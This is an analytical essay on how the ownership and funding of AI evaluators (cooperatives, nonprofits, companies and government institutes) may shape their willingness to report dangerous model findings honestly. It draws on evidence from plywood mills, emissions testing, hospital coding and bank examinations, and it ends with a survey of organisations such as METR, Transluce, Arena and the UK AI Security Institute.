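A worker cooperative offers ownership to nearly everyone who works there, whereas most staff at a large accounting firm never become partners. In *The Performance of Workers' Cooperatives*, Pérotin counts a firm as a worker cooperative if its employees own most of the capital, a majority of them are members, the others can apply to join, and each member has one vote.

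Employee share ownership is much looser than a worker cooperative. Workers may hold shares directly, receive stock options, or belong to an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP), a trust that holds shares for them. They gain when the company does well but often have little control over it. Burdín (2013), in *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?*, notes that Park and colleagues (2004) counted a public company as employee-owned if its workers held as little as 5% of the stock.

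Italy had 17,857 worker cooperatives in 2021, employing about 3% of private-sector workers, according to *Buying Out the Means of Production* (Benveniste, 2025). The United States has only a few hundred, with fewer than 7,000 workers in total.

### Why cooperatives are uncommon

The classic theory, which Ward set out in 1958 and Vanek developed in 1970, assumes that a cooperative maximises income per member, where an ordinary company maximises total profit. This leads to a strange prediction. Imagine a cooperative of AI evaluators with fixed costs of $1m a year. Ten members bring in $2m, and eight would bring in $1.76m. Then the fees that developers pay rise by half:

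| Number of members | Income per member, old fees | Income per member, higher fees |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $95,000 | $205,000 |
| 10 | $100,000 | $200,000 |

At the old fees, ten members each earn more than eight would, because they spread the fixed costs among more people. At the higher fees, the last two members bring in $180,000 each, which is less than each of the other eight could earn without them. The cooperative should therefore shrink when demand for its work grows, while a company paying salaries of $100,000 would hire more people. Partners who split profits equally are choosy about new partners for the same reason.

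Real cooperatives don't seem to behave as predicted. Burdín reports that researchers haven't confirmed the prediction, and Pérotin explains that it no longer follows if members care about keeping jobs as well as raising incomes.

Hansmann's explanation for the shortage of cooperatives is more relevant to AI evaluation. Investors mostly agree that they want more profit, but workers can disagree about pay, effort, job security and spending. Cooperatives should therefore do best where members have similar jobs and interests. The plywood mills of the Pacific Northwest, which include the best-studied cooperatives in the United States, paid nearly all their members the same hourly wage and sometimes rotated them between jobs.

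An AI evaluator's staff might include a specialist in biological weapons whom a developer would hire for several times the pay, a recent graduate, and an office manager. If each has one vote, the majority may vote to narrow the pay gaps. Benveniste studied Italian companies bought out by their workers, usually when the company was in trouble, and compared them with similar companies that restructured under conventional owners. Pay at the 90th percentile fell by 10.7%, compared with 2.2% for the median worker, even after counting the members' likely share of profits. The people who left the bought-out companies had also been better paid than those who left the comparison companies.

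An evaluator that loses its best-paid experts this way will probably find fewer problems, even if it reports all of them honestly. Some of those experts may go to work for the developers, and a specialist who hopes to do so has a reason to judge developers leniently under any form of ownership.

### Pay cuts before job cuts

If an investor-owned evaluator loses a client, the owners can lay off the people who served that client. Members of a cooperative can instead cut everyone's pay. They have more reason to accept a cut than workers in an ordinary company, who can't be sure that the owners will reverse it, because the members will decide together when to raise pay again.

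*The Behavior of Worker Cooperatives* (Craig and Pencavel, 1992) tested whether cooperatives adjust this way, using data on 41 plywood mills in Washington State between 1968 and 1986. Eleven were cooperatives, 21 were unionised companies and nine were non-union companies. All had to accept the market price of plywood, which varied widely. The table shows how they responded to a 10% rise in that price, and the same estimates apply in reverse to a fall.

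| Type of mill | Hourly pay | Number of jobs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | +9.4% | +0.3% | +9.1% |
| Unionised company | +1.9% | +7.0% | +18.2% |
| Company without a union | −0.2% | +6.1% | +15.1% |

The figures for companies without a union are imprecise because there were few such companies, but the contrast between the cooperatives and the unionised mills is very large. The cooperatives also increased their output when the price rose, which is evidence against the strange prediction above.

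The pattern is weaker in Italy. In *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms*, Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi (2006) compared about 2,000 cooperatives with over 150,000 conventional workplaces from 1982 to 1994. When a firm's sales were temporarily 10% above their trend, pay rose by about 1% in cooperatives and by 0.3 to 0.5% in conventional firms. Employment rose by about 2.7% in cooperatives and 3.8% in conventional firms. So cooperatives adjusted pay more and employment less than conventional firms did, but their employment still changed more than their pay. They also paid comparable workers about 14% less than conventional firms did. Pencavel and colleagues suggest that workers may accept lower pay in return for safer jobs.

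*New evidence on wages and employment in worker cooperatives* (Burdín and Dean, 2009) covered every cooperative in Uruguay's social security records from 1996 to 2005, along with their conventional competitors. According to Pérotin's summary, cooperatives adjusted their members' pay more than conventional firms did when prices changed, and cut jobs less and more slowly in a recession. They didn't adjust non-members' pay in the same way, so members bore most of the risk.

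But members don't always protect workers who aren't members. Mondragon, a group of cooperatives in the Basque Country that employs about 85,000 people, cut 10,000 jobs after the 2008 financial crisis. Members took pay cuts in some of its businesses, but the group laid off non-members on a large scale. An AI evaluator that relied on contractors to run its tests could do the same, leaving the people who know the results most directly with the least protection.

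Cooperatives seem to be durable. Burdín followed 29,125 new Uruguayan firms, 223 of them cooperatives, between 1997 and 2009. Among firms that started with at least six workers, cooperatives were 29% less likely to close in any given period, after adjusting for tax differences. When he looked at sectors separately, he found the advantage in services, where firms need less capital, but not in manufacturing or transport. AI evaluation is a service, though its computing costs are high.

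### When a large client threatens to leave

These studies measured pay, jobs and survival, so the case for a worker-owned AI evaluator rests on inference. Suppose an evaluator has 50 staff who each earn $150,000 a year. One developer provides a fifth of its income and keeps a team of ten busy. The team finds that the developer's new model is dangerous, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the client for a year by 40 percentage points.

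| Evaluator's response to losing the client | Who loses pay | Loss per person | Expected loss per person from a harsh report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay off the client's team | 10 people | $150,000 | $60,000 |
| Cut everyone's pay by a fifth | 50 people | $30,000 | $12,000 |

The expected loss to the staff as a whole is $600,000 either way, but the people who write the report lose only a fifth as much if everyone shares the loss. A researcher who would soften a finding to avoid an expected loss of $60,000 might well refuse to do so to avoid one of $12,000. This is the best argument for a cooperative, and it applies to honest mistakes too, since people who fear for their jobs may convince themselves that the client is right.

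The other 40 people now have a reason to care about the report. Under investor ownership, they would have kept their jobs and salaries regardless of its findings. In the cooperative, each of them stands to lose $12,000, and together they have 80% of the votes. They haven't seen the test results, and they may sincerely believe that their colleagues are exaggerating. Even if the cooperative's rules bar members from voting on individual reports, they can elect a manager who promises to keep clients happy.

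Sharing a loss also works less well when the loss is larger. If the developer provided 60% of the evaluator's income, everyone would have to take a $90,000 pay cut, and many would quit. The plywood mills could wait for prices to recover, but a developer that leaves over a harsh report may never come back.

Members also can't spread their risk. A venture capital fund can own parts of dozens of companies and do well even if most of them fail. Members of a cooperative depend on it for their pay, and often have some of their savings in it as well. Losing a client might cost a member both, but would cost the fund only a small part of its portfolio. This makes members cautious, which could make their reports either less or more honest. They may soften a report for fear of losing the client, or refuse to soften it for fear that someone will expose them and ruin the evaluator.

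The answer depends partly on how long members expect to stay. In most Italian cooperatives, a member who leaves gets back the money they put in but no share of later profits. Members may therefore undervalue anything that happens after they leave, which economists call the horizon problem. An investor who plans to sell has a worse version of this problem. In the earlier example, the investor counted all $1.5m of the business that softening a report would save, but only half of the $2m expected cost of exposure.

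Suppose that a member will retire when the investor would have sold, and that half of the lost business and half of the risk of exposure fall after that date. The member weighs their share of $750,000 in lost business against their share of a $1m expected loss from exposure, and reports honestly. This incentive can easily reverse, because exposure often takes years. If three-quarters of the risk falls after retirement, the expected loss from exposure before retirement drops to $500,000, and the member, like the investor, has a reason to soften the report.

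Some cooperatives let members sell their stakes at a market price, so those members face more of the investor's problem. The plywood cooperatives had such shares. Craig and Pencavel found the shares remarkably cheap for the income they brought, so members couldn't have counted on a buyer to pay for all the future business they had protected.

### What plywood workers reported about accidents

Accident records suggest that ownership may affect reporting. Grunberg (1986), in *Safety, Productivity and the Social Relations in Production*, compared ten plywood cooperatives with four conventional firms in the Pacific Northwest and found that the cooperatives recorded more accidents. Grunberg concluded that this was because cooperatives tended to over-report accidents while conventional firms under-reported them.

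A recorded accident rate depends on how many accidents happen and how many of them people report. A company that records 60 of its 100 accidents will appear safer than a cooperative that records 72 of its 80. AI evaluations have the same problem. An evaluator that publishes more alarming findings than its competitors may have tested riskier models, looked harder, or been more willing to report what it found.

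Galizzi, Miesmaa and colleagues found in *Injured Workers' Underreporting in the Health Care Industry* that workers at four American health care facilities reported only 63% of their serious injuries. Their reasons for not reporting the rest included lack of time, doubts about whether they qualified for compensation, and worries about their income, reputation and careers. Members of a cooperative elect the board that hires their managers, so they may have less to fear from reporting an injury.

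But reporting may not explain the whole difference. *The Relationship of Employee Ownership and Participation to Workplace Safety* (Grunberg, Moore and Greenberg, 1996) surveyed 1,285 wood products workers about safety rather than relying on company records. They worked at cooperatives, companies with ESOPs, and conventional companies with and without unions. On various measures, the cooperatives and ESOP companies were either no safer than the conventional companies or less safe. If the workers' answers were accurate, at least some of the cooperatives' extra accidents may have been real.

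Grunberg and colleagues discuss these results in light of the employee-owned firms' precarious finances. If money was the reason, the results are a bad sign for a struggling cooperative of AI evaluators. The mill workers would have been risking injury to themselves to keep the business going, whereas evaluators who softened a report would be putting the strangers who read it at risk.

Other researchers are more positive about employee ownership. Kardas (1997), in *Employee Ownership, Participation and Workplace Safety*, questioned the assumptions behind the 1996 study and reviewed other safety records from Washington State and Canada. Palis and Kruse (2024) reported preliminary evidence that American workplaces with an ESOP tend to have fewer safety incidents than others, across industries. Employee-owners may work more safely, or they may report fewer of their accidents because accidents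 can lower the value of their shares.

All this evidence is about workers who report on their own workplace. It suggests that ownership might make staff less afraid of their managers, which would help when a manager wants to tone down a draft. But it has little bearing on whether staff would stand up to a client whose fees pay their wages.

### Employee shareholders and whistleblowing

An employee who sees a colleague soften a report can object inside the firm or tell someone outside it. Owning part of the firm may make it easier to object internally but more expensive to tell an outsider. In the earlier example, exposure of a softened report would cost the evaluator $20m of business. If the evaluator were a 50-person cooperative, a member who went to a journalist would therefore lose about $400,000, and so would each of their colleagues. An employee with no stake in the firm wouldn't bear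 that loss, although they might lose their job.

In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (2016), Call, Kedia and Rajgopal looked for this effect in stock options, which let employees buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. Misreporting usually inflates the share price, so options give ordinary employees a financial reason to keep it secret. The sample covered 663 American companies that faced litigation for financial misreporting between 1996 and 2011, according to Fortune (2017). Kedia and Rajgopal also worked on the Moody's studies.

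According to CFO, these companies gave ordinary employees options averaging 2.49% of their shares while they were misreporting, compared with 1.62% at similar companies. Grants fell once the misreporting ended. Misreporting companies that avoided a whistleblower had granted options equal to 2.44% of their shares, compared with 1.37% at those that had one.

Call and colleagues interpret this as managers discouraging employees from speaking up. In a published reply to the study, Sloan (2016) calls the evidence largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects. For instance, a company with an inflated share price can pay its staff cheaply in options, and might do so for reasons unrelated to whistleblowing. The options were not randomly assigned, and the companies had all been caught in wrongdoing or at least accused of it, so the sample leaves out any that kept their employees quiet permanently.

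If the effect is real, it matters most for venture-backed AI evaluators, which often pay staff partly in options. An option is worth a lot if the company sells for a high price and nothing if it doesn't, so a scandal just before a sale could wipe out years of expected pay. If a cooperative's members can only get back what they put in, they have no share price to protect, but they could still lose their incomes.

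Giving all the staff a stake can also change whether softening a report pays, and not only how much. Suppose it halves the chance of exposure from 10% to 5%, so that the expected cost of softening falls from $2m to $1m. If a harsh report would put $1.5m of business at risk, the firm would have done better to publish it before, but now does better to soften it.

Members of a cooperative may not need to take concerns outside the firm as often, because they can challenge a manager openly and vote to replace the board. But if most members want to keep the client, an open argument may only show the dissenter that they are outnumbered. The bought-out companies in Benveniste's study were about a third more likely than the comparison companies to have no managers. A flatter organisation gives fewer people the power to rewrite a colleague's findings, though it may leave nobody to check them.

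### When the inspected own the inspector

Cooperatives can belong to borrowers, shoppers, farmers, tenants or insurance customers as well as to workers (Pencavel, 2018, *Worker Cooperatives*). An AI evaluator run as a cooperative could belong to its staff, the readers of its reports or the developers whose models it tests, and these owners would want different reports.

The Associated Press, an American news agency, belongs to newspapers and broadcasters that publish its reporting. The owners suffer if the reporting is wrong, so they have good reason to want it accurate. Insurers that owned an AI evaluator would have a similar reason, because they would lose money if they relied on a lenient report and insured a dangerous model. Large insurers are also few enough to organise such an evaluator, unlike most readers of AI evaluations.

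Germany's TÜV companies, which inspect cars, lifts and industrial equipment, grew out of associations of boiler owners. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim in 1865, local owners formed an association to have their boilers inspected. This arrangement had an obvious conflict of interest, but the owners also wanted accurate inspections, because a lenient one could lead to an explosion that destroyed their factory or killed them.

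Organic farmers who certify one another have a weaker reason to be strict. California Certified Organic Farmers began in 1973 as a group of growers who did this. Suppose 100 farmers share a label, and one of them can save $10,000 by using a banned pesticide, which would eventually cost the group $50,000 in lost sales. That farmer would keep the full $10,000 but bear only $500 of the loss. Each farmer would like a lenient inspection for themselves and strict ones for the other 99, so the group has reason to inspect strictly, as long as customers are likely to find out about cheating.

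AI developers could set up a similar evaluator, and might call it a cooperative. They would have some reason to be strict with each other, because a disaster caused by one developer's model could bring tough regulation for all of them. But there are only a few leading developers, so they could agree to be lenient with one another more easily than 100 farmers could. And unlike the boiler owners, they would escape most of the harm if a lenient evaluation let a dangerous model through.

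## For-profit, nonprofit and government bodies compared

Companies, nonprofits and government bodies sometimes do the same reporting job. In the United States, private garages and state officials have both tested car exhausts, for-profit, nonprofit and government hospitals all tell insurers how ill their patients are, and federal and state examiners grade the same banks. Some of these bodies are much stricter than others, often for reasons other than ownership.

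### Different clients, different staff

Suppose a for-profit and a nonprofit evaluator each test 100 AI models and report exactly what they find. If 10 of the for-profit's models are dangerous and 30 of the nonprofit's are, the for-profit will report a third as many dangerous models and look lenient. It is just as easy to mistake a dishonest evaluator for an honest one when its clients are riskier, as in the example of the plywood mills' accident records.

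If nonprofit evaluators report more honestly than for-profit ones, their ownership form may not be the reason. Economists call this a selection problem. Staff as well as clients can cause it, because nonprofits may attract people who are already honest.

Researchers can isolate the effect of ownership more clearly by comparing two bodies' reports on the same case, or by following an organisation whose owner changes. Two bodies reporting on the same case may still differ in who pays them and who chooses them.

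### Garages with customers to lose

California drivers had to pass an exhaust test every two years, usually at a private garage of their choice. *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market* (Hubbard, 1998) studied whether garages helped cars pass. State officials also tested about 2,500 randomly chosen cars a year at the roadside, which provided a comparison. A follow-up paper, *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001), reports that private inspectors cut the share of cars that failed from about 40% to about 20%. They could do this by warming up the engine before measuring the exhaust, or by going easy on the visual check. Some drivers may also have had their cars fixed before the test, which would account for part of the gap.

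Public ownership may not explain all of this large difference, because the officials' position differed from the garages' in other ways. Drivers hadn't chosen the officials, couldn't take their business elsewhere, and faced no penalty for failing. Garages had a strong reason to please drivers, who were 30% more likely to return to a garage where they had passed than to one where they had failed. Each additional failure per month eventually cost a garage about $47 a month in inspection profits.

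New-car dealers were as strict as the officials with recent cars whose emission repairs were under warranty. A driver who doesn't pay for the repair has less reason to resent a failed test. The same dealers were more lenient with older cars, so the dealers' ownership form can't explain why they treated the two groups of cars differently.

Hubbard also found that garages with more inspectors failed more cars, and that chains such as Sears were stricter than independent garages. These findings support the earlier prediction that small shares of the surplus help keep reports honest, although a chain also has a brand to protect. Pierce and Toffel (2013), in *The Role of Organizational Scope and Governance in Strengthening Private Monitoring*, analysed millions of emissions tests and found that a station's other lines of business and how it is governed can make it stricter.

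New York fixes the price of a vehicle emissions test, so stations can't compete by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles led a station to pass about one more of every 100 cars that should have failed. The effect came from cars built before 2001, because the rules made it easier for mechanics to get away with wiping those cars' fault codes before the test. AI evaluators have far more discretion than these mechanics did.

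Each nearby competitor raised the pass rate at new stations about four times as much as at established ones. About three-quarters of new stations closed within two years, so they badly needed customers, as a young AI evaluator might.

Another 442 stations tested only their own organisation's vehicles. They belonged to city governments, universities, electricity companies and the telephone company Verizon. Where there were no other stations nearby, their pass rate was 4.3 percentage points lower than that of stations open to the public, after adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage. Their pass rates also didn't rise with the number of stations nearby. Police cars and repair vans may wear out faster than family cars of the same age, which could explain the lower pass rate but not why it didn't rise where there were more stations. These stations had public, nonprofit and investor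 owners, but none of them could lose customers to another station.

Bennett and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that inspectors who change jobs adopt the pass rate of their new station. Leniency therefore seems to depend more on the station than on the kind of person it attracts.

### Diagnoses that bring in money

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, pays hospitals more for patients with more serious diagnoses. Exaggerating a diagnosis to get a higher payment is called upcoding. Hospitals are useful to study because large numbers of nonprofits and for-profits face this same temptation. However, they are more like developers testing their own models than third-party evaluators, because they report on their own patients and keep the extra money. An evaluator that softens a finding helps the developer and hopes to get more work later.

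In the 1990s, Medicare paid about $2,000 more for a patient with a respiratory infection than for one with pneumonia, and the two categories are often hard to tell apart. *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?* (Silverman and Skinner, 2001) tracked how often hospitals chose the most expensive code for these patients. It is an early version of their 2004 article, *Medicare upcoding and hospital ownership*.

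| Hospital's ownership | Rise in share given the most expensive code, 1989–1996 |
|---|---|
| Nonprofit throughout | 10 percentage points |
| For-profit throughout | 23 percentage points |
| Converted to for-profit | 37 percentage points |

Because these are changes over time, a constant difference between the hospitals' patients can't explain them. The converted hospitals seem to provide the best evidence, since each had both kinds of owner. But Cutler and Horwitz count only 330 conversions between 1970 and 1995, about 7% of nonprofit hospitals. Buyers may have looked for hospitals that had been coding cautiously and had the most to gain from a change. If so, the new owners did cause the upcoding, but converting a typical nonprofit would have had a smaller effect.

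Silverman and Skinner also found some evidence that nonprofits in areas with many for-profit hospitals upcoded almost as much as the for-profits did. They may have copied their competitors or needed the money to keep up with them. Upcoding fell significantly after 1996, following lawsuits and bad publicity, so hospitals also responded to the risk of exposure.

More recent evidence doesn't always favour nonprofits. *Diagnostic Coding Intensity among a Pneumonia Inpatient Cohort* found that private nonprofit hospitals coded more intensively than for-profit hospitals, and that state and local government hospitals coded much less intensively. Intensive coding may be thorough rather than dishonest, and the comparison doesn't distinguish between the two.

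Amaravadi, Prusynski and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sick to be True?*, dealt better with differences between patients. They studied over 4.8 million cases in which a patient left hospital and entered a skilled nursing facility within three days. The hospital and the facility each recorded the patient's illnesses, so the hospital's record worked a little like a back-check. In October 2018, Medicare finalised a plan to pay the facilities, but not the hospitals, according to how ill their patients were. The facilities began recording more illness, even after subtracting the change in the hospitals' records for the same patients:

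| Owner of the facility | Diagnoses per patient | Score for severity of illness |
|---|---|---|
| For-profit | +7.4% | +14.1% |
| Nonprofit or government | +6.0% | +11.5% |

The new payment rule therefore had about four-fifths as much effect on nonprofit and government facilities as on for-profit ones. The difference was statistically significant for the severity score but not for the number of diagnoses. When the researchers left out the year before the new payments began, the difference grew and was significant on both measures. But some of the additional diagnoses were probably correct. Facilities had recorded weight loss in only 3.8% of patients before the change, and many may not have bothered to record it. For-profit facilities might also have improved their paperwork faster.

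Nonprofits can have their own reasons to exaggerate. Gupta studied hospitals that gained over $3bn by exploiting a loophole in Medicare payments. For-profit hospitals passed much of the money to executives and shareholders, while nonprofits spent most of it on running the hospital, and their death rates fell modestly. In the earlier example, a nonprofit director gained only 2% of any surplus, in pay and perks. But a director who cares about what the evaluator could do with the rest has much more to gain, and may feel less guilty about softening a report if the client's fee will pay for more safety research.

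Misreporting may also happen when the benefit goes to the people an organisation serves. Bennett and colleagues describe work by Snyder, who found in 2010 that competition led nonprofit liver-transplant centres to exaggerate how ill their patients were. The centres admitted patients to intensive care unnecessarily, which moved them up the waiting list.

Nursing homes also report on themselves to the public. Medicare gives each home up to five stars, based on visits by independent inspectors and on staffing and quality figures that the home supplies. Brookings explains that a home with three stars from the inspectors can reach five through its own figures. *Winning at All Costs* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2018) studied 1,219 Californian homes from 2009 to 2013. According to NIHCM Foundation's *Do Nursing Homes Inflate Their Medicare Star Ratings* (2017), the study used homes with no sign of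 inflated figures to predict the highest rating each of the others should have had, and flagged any home rated above its prediction.

Chief Healthcare Executive reports that the researchers flagged between 6% and 8.5% of nursing homes, and that larger and for-profit homes were more likely to be flagged. Nobody went back to count the nurses, however, and the prediction could be wrong for a home that had actually improved. It could also be wrong more often among for-profit homes if they differ from the homes the researchers used to build it.

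### Two government examiners and one bank

Borrowers choose who rates them, which complicates comparisons of rating agencies. American bank examinations largely avoid this problem because the bank doesn't choose which examiner comes next. Since the 1990s, the law has required federal and state examiners to take turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both apply the same rules and finish by rating the bank's condition.

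Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, found that when federal and state examiners took turns examining the same bank, the federal examiners were about twice as likely to downgrade it. The gap appeared in every component of the rating, including loan quality and management. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examiners, and some of these changes began shortly before the federal examiners' turn. State supervisors complained that two of the four researchers worked at Federal Reserve Banks, but the rotation made it hard for anyone's sympathies to influence which banks each side examined.

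More banks failed in states whose examiners were lenient compared with federal ones. A 2013 version of the study, by Agarwal and colleagues, also found that a bank was more likely to get into severe trouble later if state examiners had been more lenient towards it than federal examiners. Stricter examiners aren't necessarily more accurate, but these findings suggest that the state examiners were missing or playing down real problems.

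Fees could explain the state regulators' leniency. These banks paid fees to state regulators but not federal ones, and could leave if they disliked their supervisor. In the 2012 version, the gap between federal and state examiners was wider for larger banks, which paid higher fees. But a large bank also matters more to the local economy, so an examiner who cared only about local jobs might treat it leniently too.

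The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* favours the local explanation, linking the gap to how much weight examiners gave to local economic conditions and, to some extent, to differences in the regulators' resources. It found no support for the idea that state regulators were acting out of self-interest, such as the hope of a job at a bank. A state examiner might sincerely worry that a downgrade would make a bank cut its lending in a struggling town. The earlier inequality leaves out this motive because the examiner gains no money. A minister in charge of a government AI institute may have a similar motive.

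Local examiners may still be worth having. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) found that after a US bank regulator closed some of its field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and lent more than similar banks nearby. This made them more likely to fail. In DeAngelo's terms, an examiner who works close to a bank may be better at finding problems, even if they are more reluctant to report them. The same may be true of embedded AI evaluators.

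### Industry money and nonprofit researchers

Many people who test drugs work at universities and nonprofit hospitals, often with money from the drug's maker. A nonprofit AI evaluator that takes developers' fees is in a similar position. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to The Medical Republic's *More reasons to question drug-funded research*, company-funded studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion, but showed no clear difference in how they reported harms.

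Company-funded studies were 17% less likely than other studies to reach conclusions that agreed with their own results. This mismatch is close to what softening means for an AI evaluator. The estimate comes from only six papers, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 30%. Companies may fund studies mainly of products they expect to work, in which case many of the favourable results would be true, but that wouldn't explain the mismatch.

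Companies can also influence a study before there are any results, including through the choice of question, the design and the analysis (Medical Xpress, 2017). Lundh and colleagues found that standard checks for bias didn't explain the more favourable results, so a reader who looks only for obvious flaws in an evaluation may miss the sponsor's influence.

The review grouped studies by funder rather than by the researchers' employer, so it can't show whether nonprofit researchers resist a sponsor's influence better than a company's own scientists do. But it gives a reason to ask who funds a nonprofit before trusting its conclusions.

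### How well each comparison handles selection

The table ranks the main studies, from best to worst, by how well they ensured that the bodies they compare were reporting on similar cases. Even a highly ranked study may not isolate the effect of ownership, because the bodies may have worked on different terms.

| Study | What makes the cases similar | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Same bank, on a fixed rotation | Both examiners are public, so it says nothing about private ones |
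| Amaravadi and colleagues | Same patient, recorded twice within days | For-profit facilities may have kept worse records before |
| Bennett and colleagues | Same type of car, similar age and mileage | An organisation's own vehicles may have harder use |
| Hubbard | Similar cars, some tested at random | Drivers could prepare for a garage's test but not for a roadside one |
| Silverman and Skinner | Changes over time within each group of hospitals | Hospitals that converted were unusual |
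| Han and colleagues | Predictions based on apparently honest homes | The predictions may suit some kinds of home better than others |
| Lundh and colleagues | Little beyond the type of product | Companies choose which products to study |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. For example, Hubbard's roadside sample was random, but Bennett and colleagues had far more data and could compare cars that were easy to cheat on with cars that weren't.

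Amaravadi and colleagues' study has the best controls of those comparing for-profits with nonprofits, and the gap it found is small compared with the effect of the payment rule on both. The gap between federal and state bank examiners is much larger, although both work for governments. Public bodies can evidently differ widely in strictness, depending on which government runs them and what other goals it has.

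No study appears to have rotated for-profit and nonprofit evaluators over the same cases. AI models would suit such a study unusually well because two evaluators can test identical copies of a model in the same week, if the developer gives them the same access, whereas a bank changes between examinations.

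## Who owns and funds today's AI evaluators

When a developer releases a major AI model, it usually publishes a system card describing the model and how it was tested. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML, listed every evaluation cited in 75 of these cards and traced each one to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. Outside organisations ran the other 166 or so, and the same ones appear in different developers' cards. Some of them take money from developers they help to evaluate.

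Outside evaluators get their money largely from a small set of foundations, companies and governments. Some overlap would occur by chance. If ten evaluators each picked one of ten funders at random, three or four funders would typically have no evaluator and others would have two or three. The study found that the real funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce.

These figures depend on what developers, evaluators and funders choose to disclose. Developers can leave out an unflattering outside evaluation or use an evaluator without naming it, so the true share of outside work may be higher than 32%. Funding is less concentrated than it looks if the undisclosed funders are mostly small donors, but more concentrated if the same few foundations give through intermediaries. Counting evaluations also doesn't measure how much each one mattered, since a routine test and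 a long investigation may each count once.

### Eight evaluators

Brundage and colleagues describe a field with a few specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies. The table covers eight evaluators with different forms of ownership, as of late 2026.

| Evaluator | Legal form and control | Main funding | Paid by developers? | Other ties to developers |
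|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit, run by its board | Donations, plus a small EU contract | No | Free tokens and model access |
| Transluce | Nonprofit, run by its board | Donations, some from developers' employees | Not for evaluations so far | Works inside OpenAI |
| Epoch AI | Nonprofit, run by its board | Grants and contracts | Yes, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Joint report with Google DeepMind |
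| Apollo Research | Began as a nonprofit, apparently now a public benefit corporation | Grants at first | Unclear | Works inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Public benefit corporation owned by founders, staff and investors | Venture capital | Unclear for its work at OpenAI | Anthropic is an investor; OpenAI reportedly considered buying it |
| Arena | Company owned by founders, staff and investors | Venture capital and fees | Yes | Developers test unreleased models on its site |
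| Faculty | Part of Accenture, a listed company | Accenture and client fees | Yes, by Anthropic | Accenture uses Claude and helps clients adopt it |
| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a government department | Taxes | No | The department has agreements with developers on using their AI |

A public benefit corporation is a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as profit. Its shareholders still elect the board and own the residual earnings, so in terms of ownership it is an investor-owned firm.

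Several of these organisations have changed form recently. METR started inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became a standalone nonprofit in December 2023. Arena, formerly LMArena, was a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, until its founders turned it into a company in April 2025. Investors valued it at $1.7bn less than a year later. In January 2026, Accenture agreed to buy Faculty, then an independent British company. Customers may therefore need to recheck who owns an evaluator before trusting its next report.

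Arena's history also shows how easy it is to misidentify the cause of a misleading score. Its website shows users two anonymous models' answers to the same question and ranks the models by users' votes. Meta privately tested 27 variants on the site before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites this as an example of how companies influence evaluations. A developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score is shopping for a rating, as a bond issuer might, except that it needs only one evaluator. If the 27 variants are equally good and each score has a typical random error of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average.

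Arena was still a university project when Meta ran these private tests, so investor ownership can't explain why Arena allowed them, even though they look like a service a venture-backed company would offer to please its customers. The founders may already have been planning a company, however.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* also simulated what happens when an evaluator starts charging developers to submit their models. In the simulation, developers who pay get a hint about how the hidden part of a new test is scored. In two runs that used language models, the gap between AI models' scores and users' satisfaction widened. This is weak evidence because there were only two runs and the simulation assumed that payment buys a hint. It does show one way fees can distort a ranking without anyone falsifying a score.

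Government institutes have no investors, but the governments that own them may want other things from the companies the institutes test. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. On the same day, it announced that the department that runs the institute had signed an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's AI in public services. This conflict is similar to that of a minister who hopes a developer will invest, though nothing suggests that the agreement has affected the institute's findings.

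State ownership also doesn't guarantee that an institute controls its own tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined three joint testing exercises by the international network of government institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute built test tasks about fraud and impersonation and translated data into Kiswahili, but no document shows that it ran a model. The European AI Office ran tests that others had designed. Only some of these government bodies could have repeated the evaluation on their own.

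### METR and Transluce

METR and Transluce have the same legal form but opposite policies on donations from people who work for developers. METR refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows such donations and commits Transluce to publishing what share of its revenue they provide. In 2025, Anthropic employees gave 32% of Transluce's revenue and OpenAI employees gave 6%. The donors didn't restrict how Transluce could spend the money, and no developer gave money as an organisation.

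These donors may want different things from their employers. An Anthropic employee who gives money to an AI evaluator, for example, may well want it to be strict with Anthropic. But employees of a developer often hold much of their wealth in its shares, so a report that damages the company could leave them with less to give, even if they admire the report.

If a harsh report about a developer created a 40% chance that its employees would stop donating, criticising Anthropic would cost Transluce an expected 12.8% of its revenue, and criticising OpenAI 2.4%. The donations could also give Transluce a reason to be harsh about OpenAI, whose models it now evaluates from the inside, if donors at Anthropic enjoy seeing a competitor criticised. Transluce seems to have considered this, because its policy requires it to disclose money from a developer's immediate competitors and their employees when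 it publishes findings about that developer's model.

The pressure from these donations also depends on how many people gave them. Losing a single donor who gave the whole 32% could force Transluce to lay off staff, but losing one of 50 small donors would hardly matter. The policy gives percentages for each company's employees but not the number of donors.

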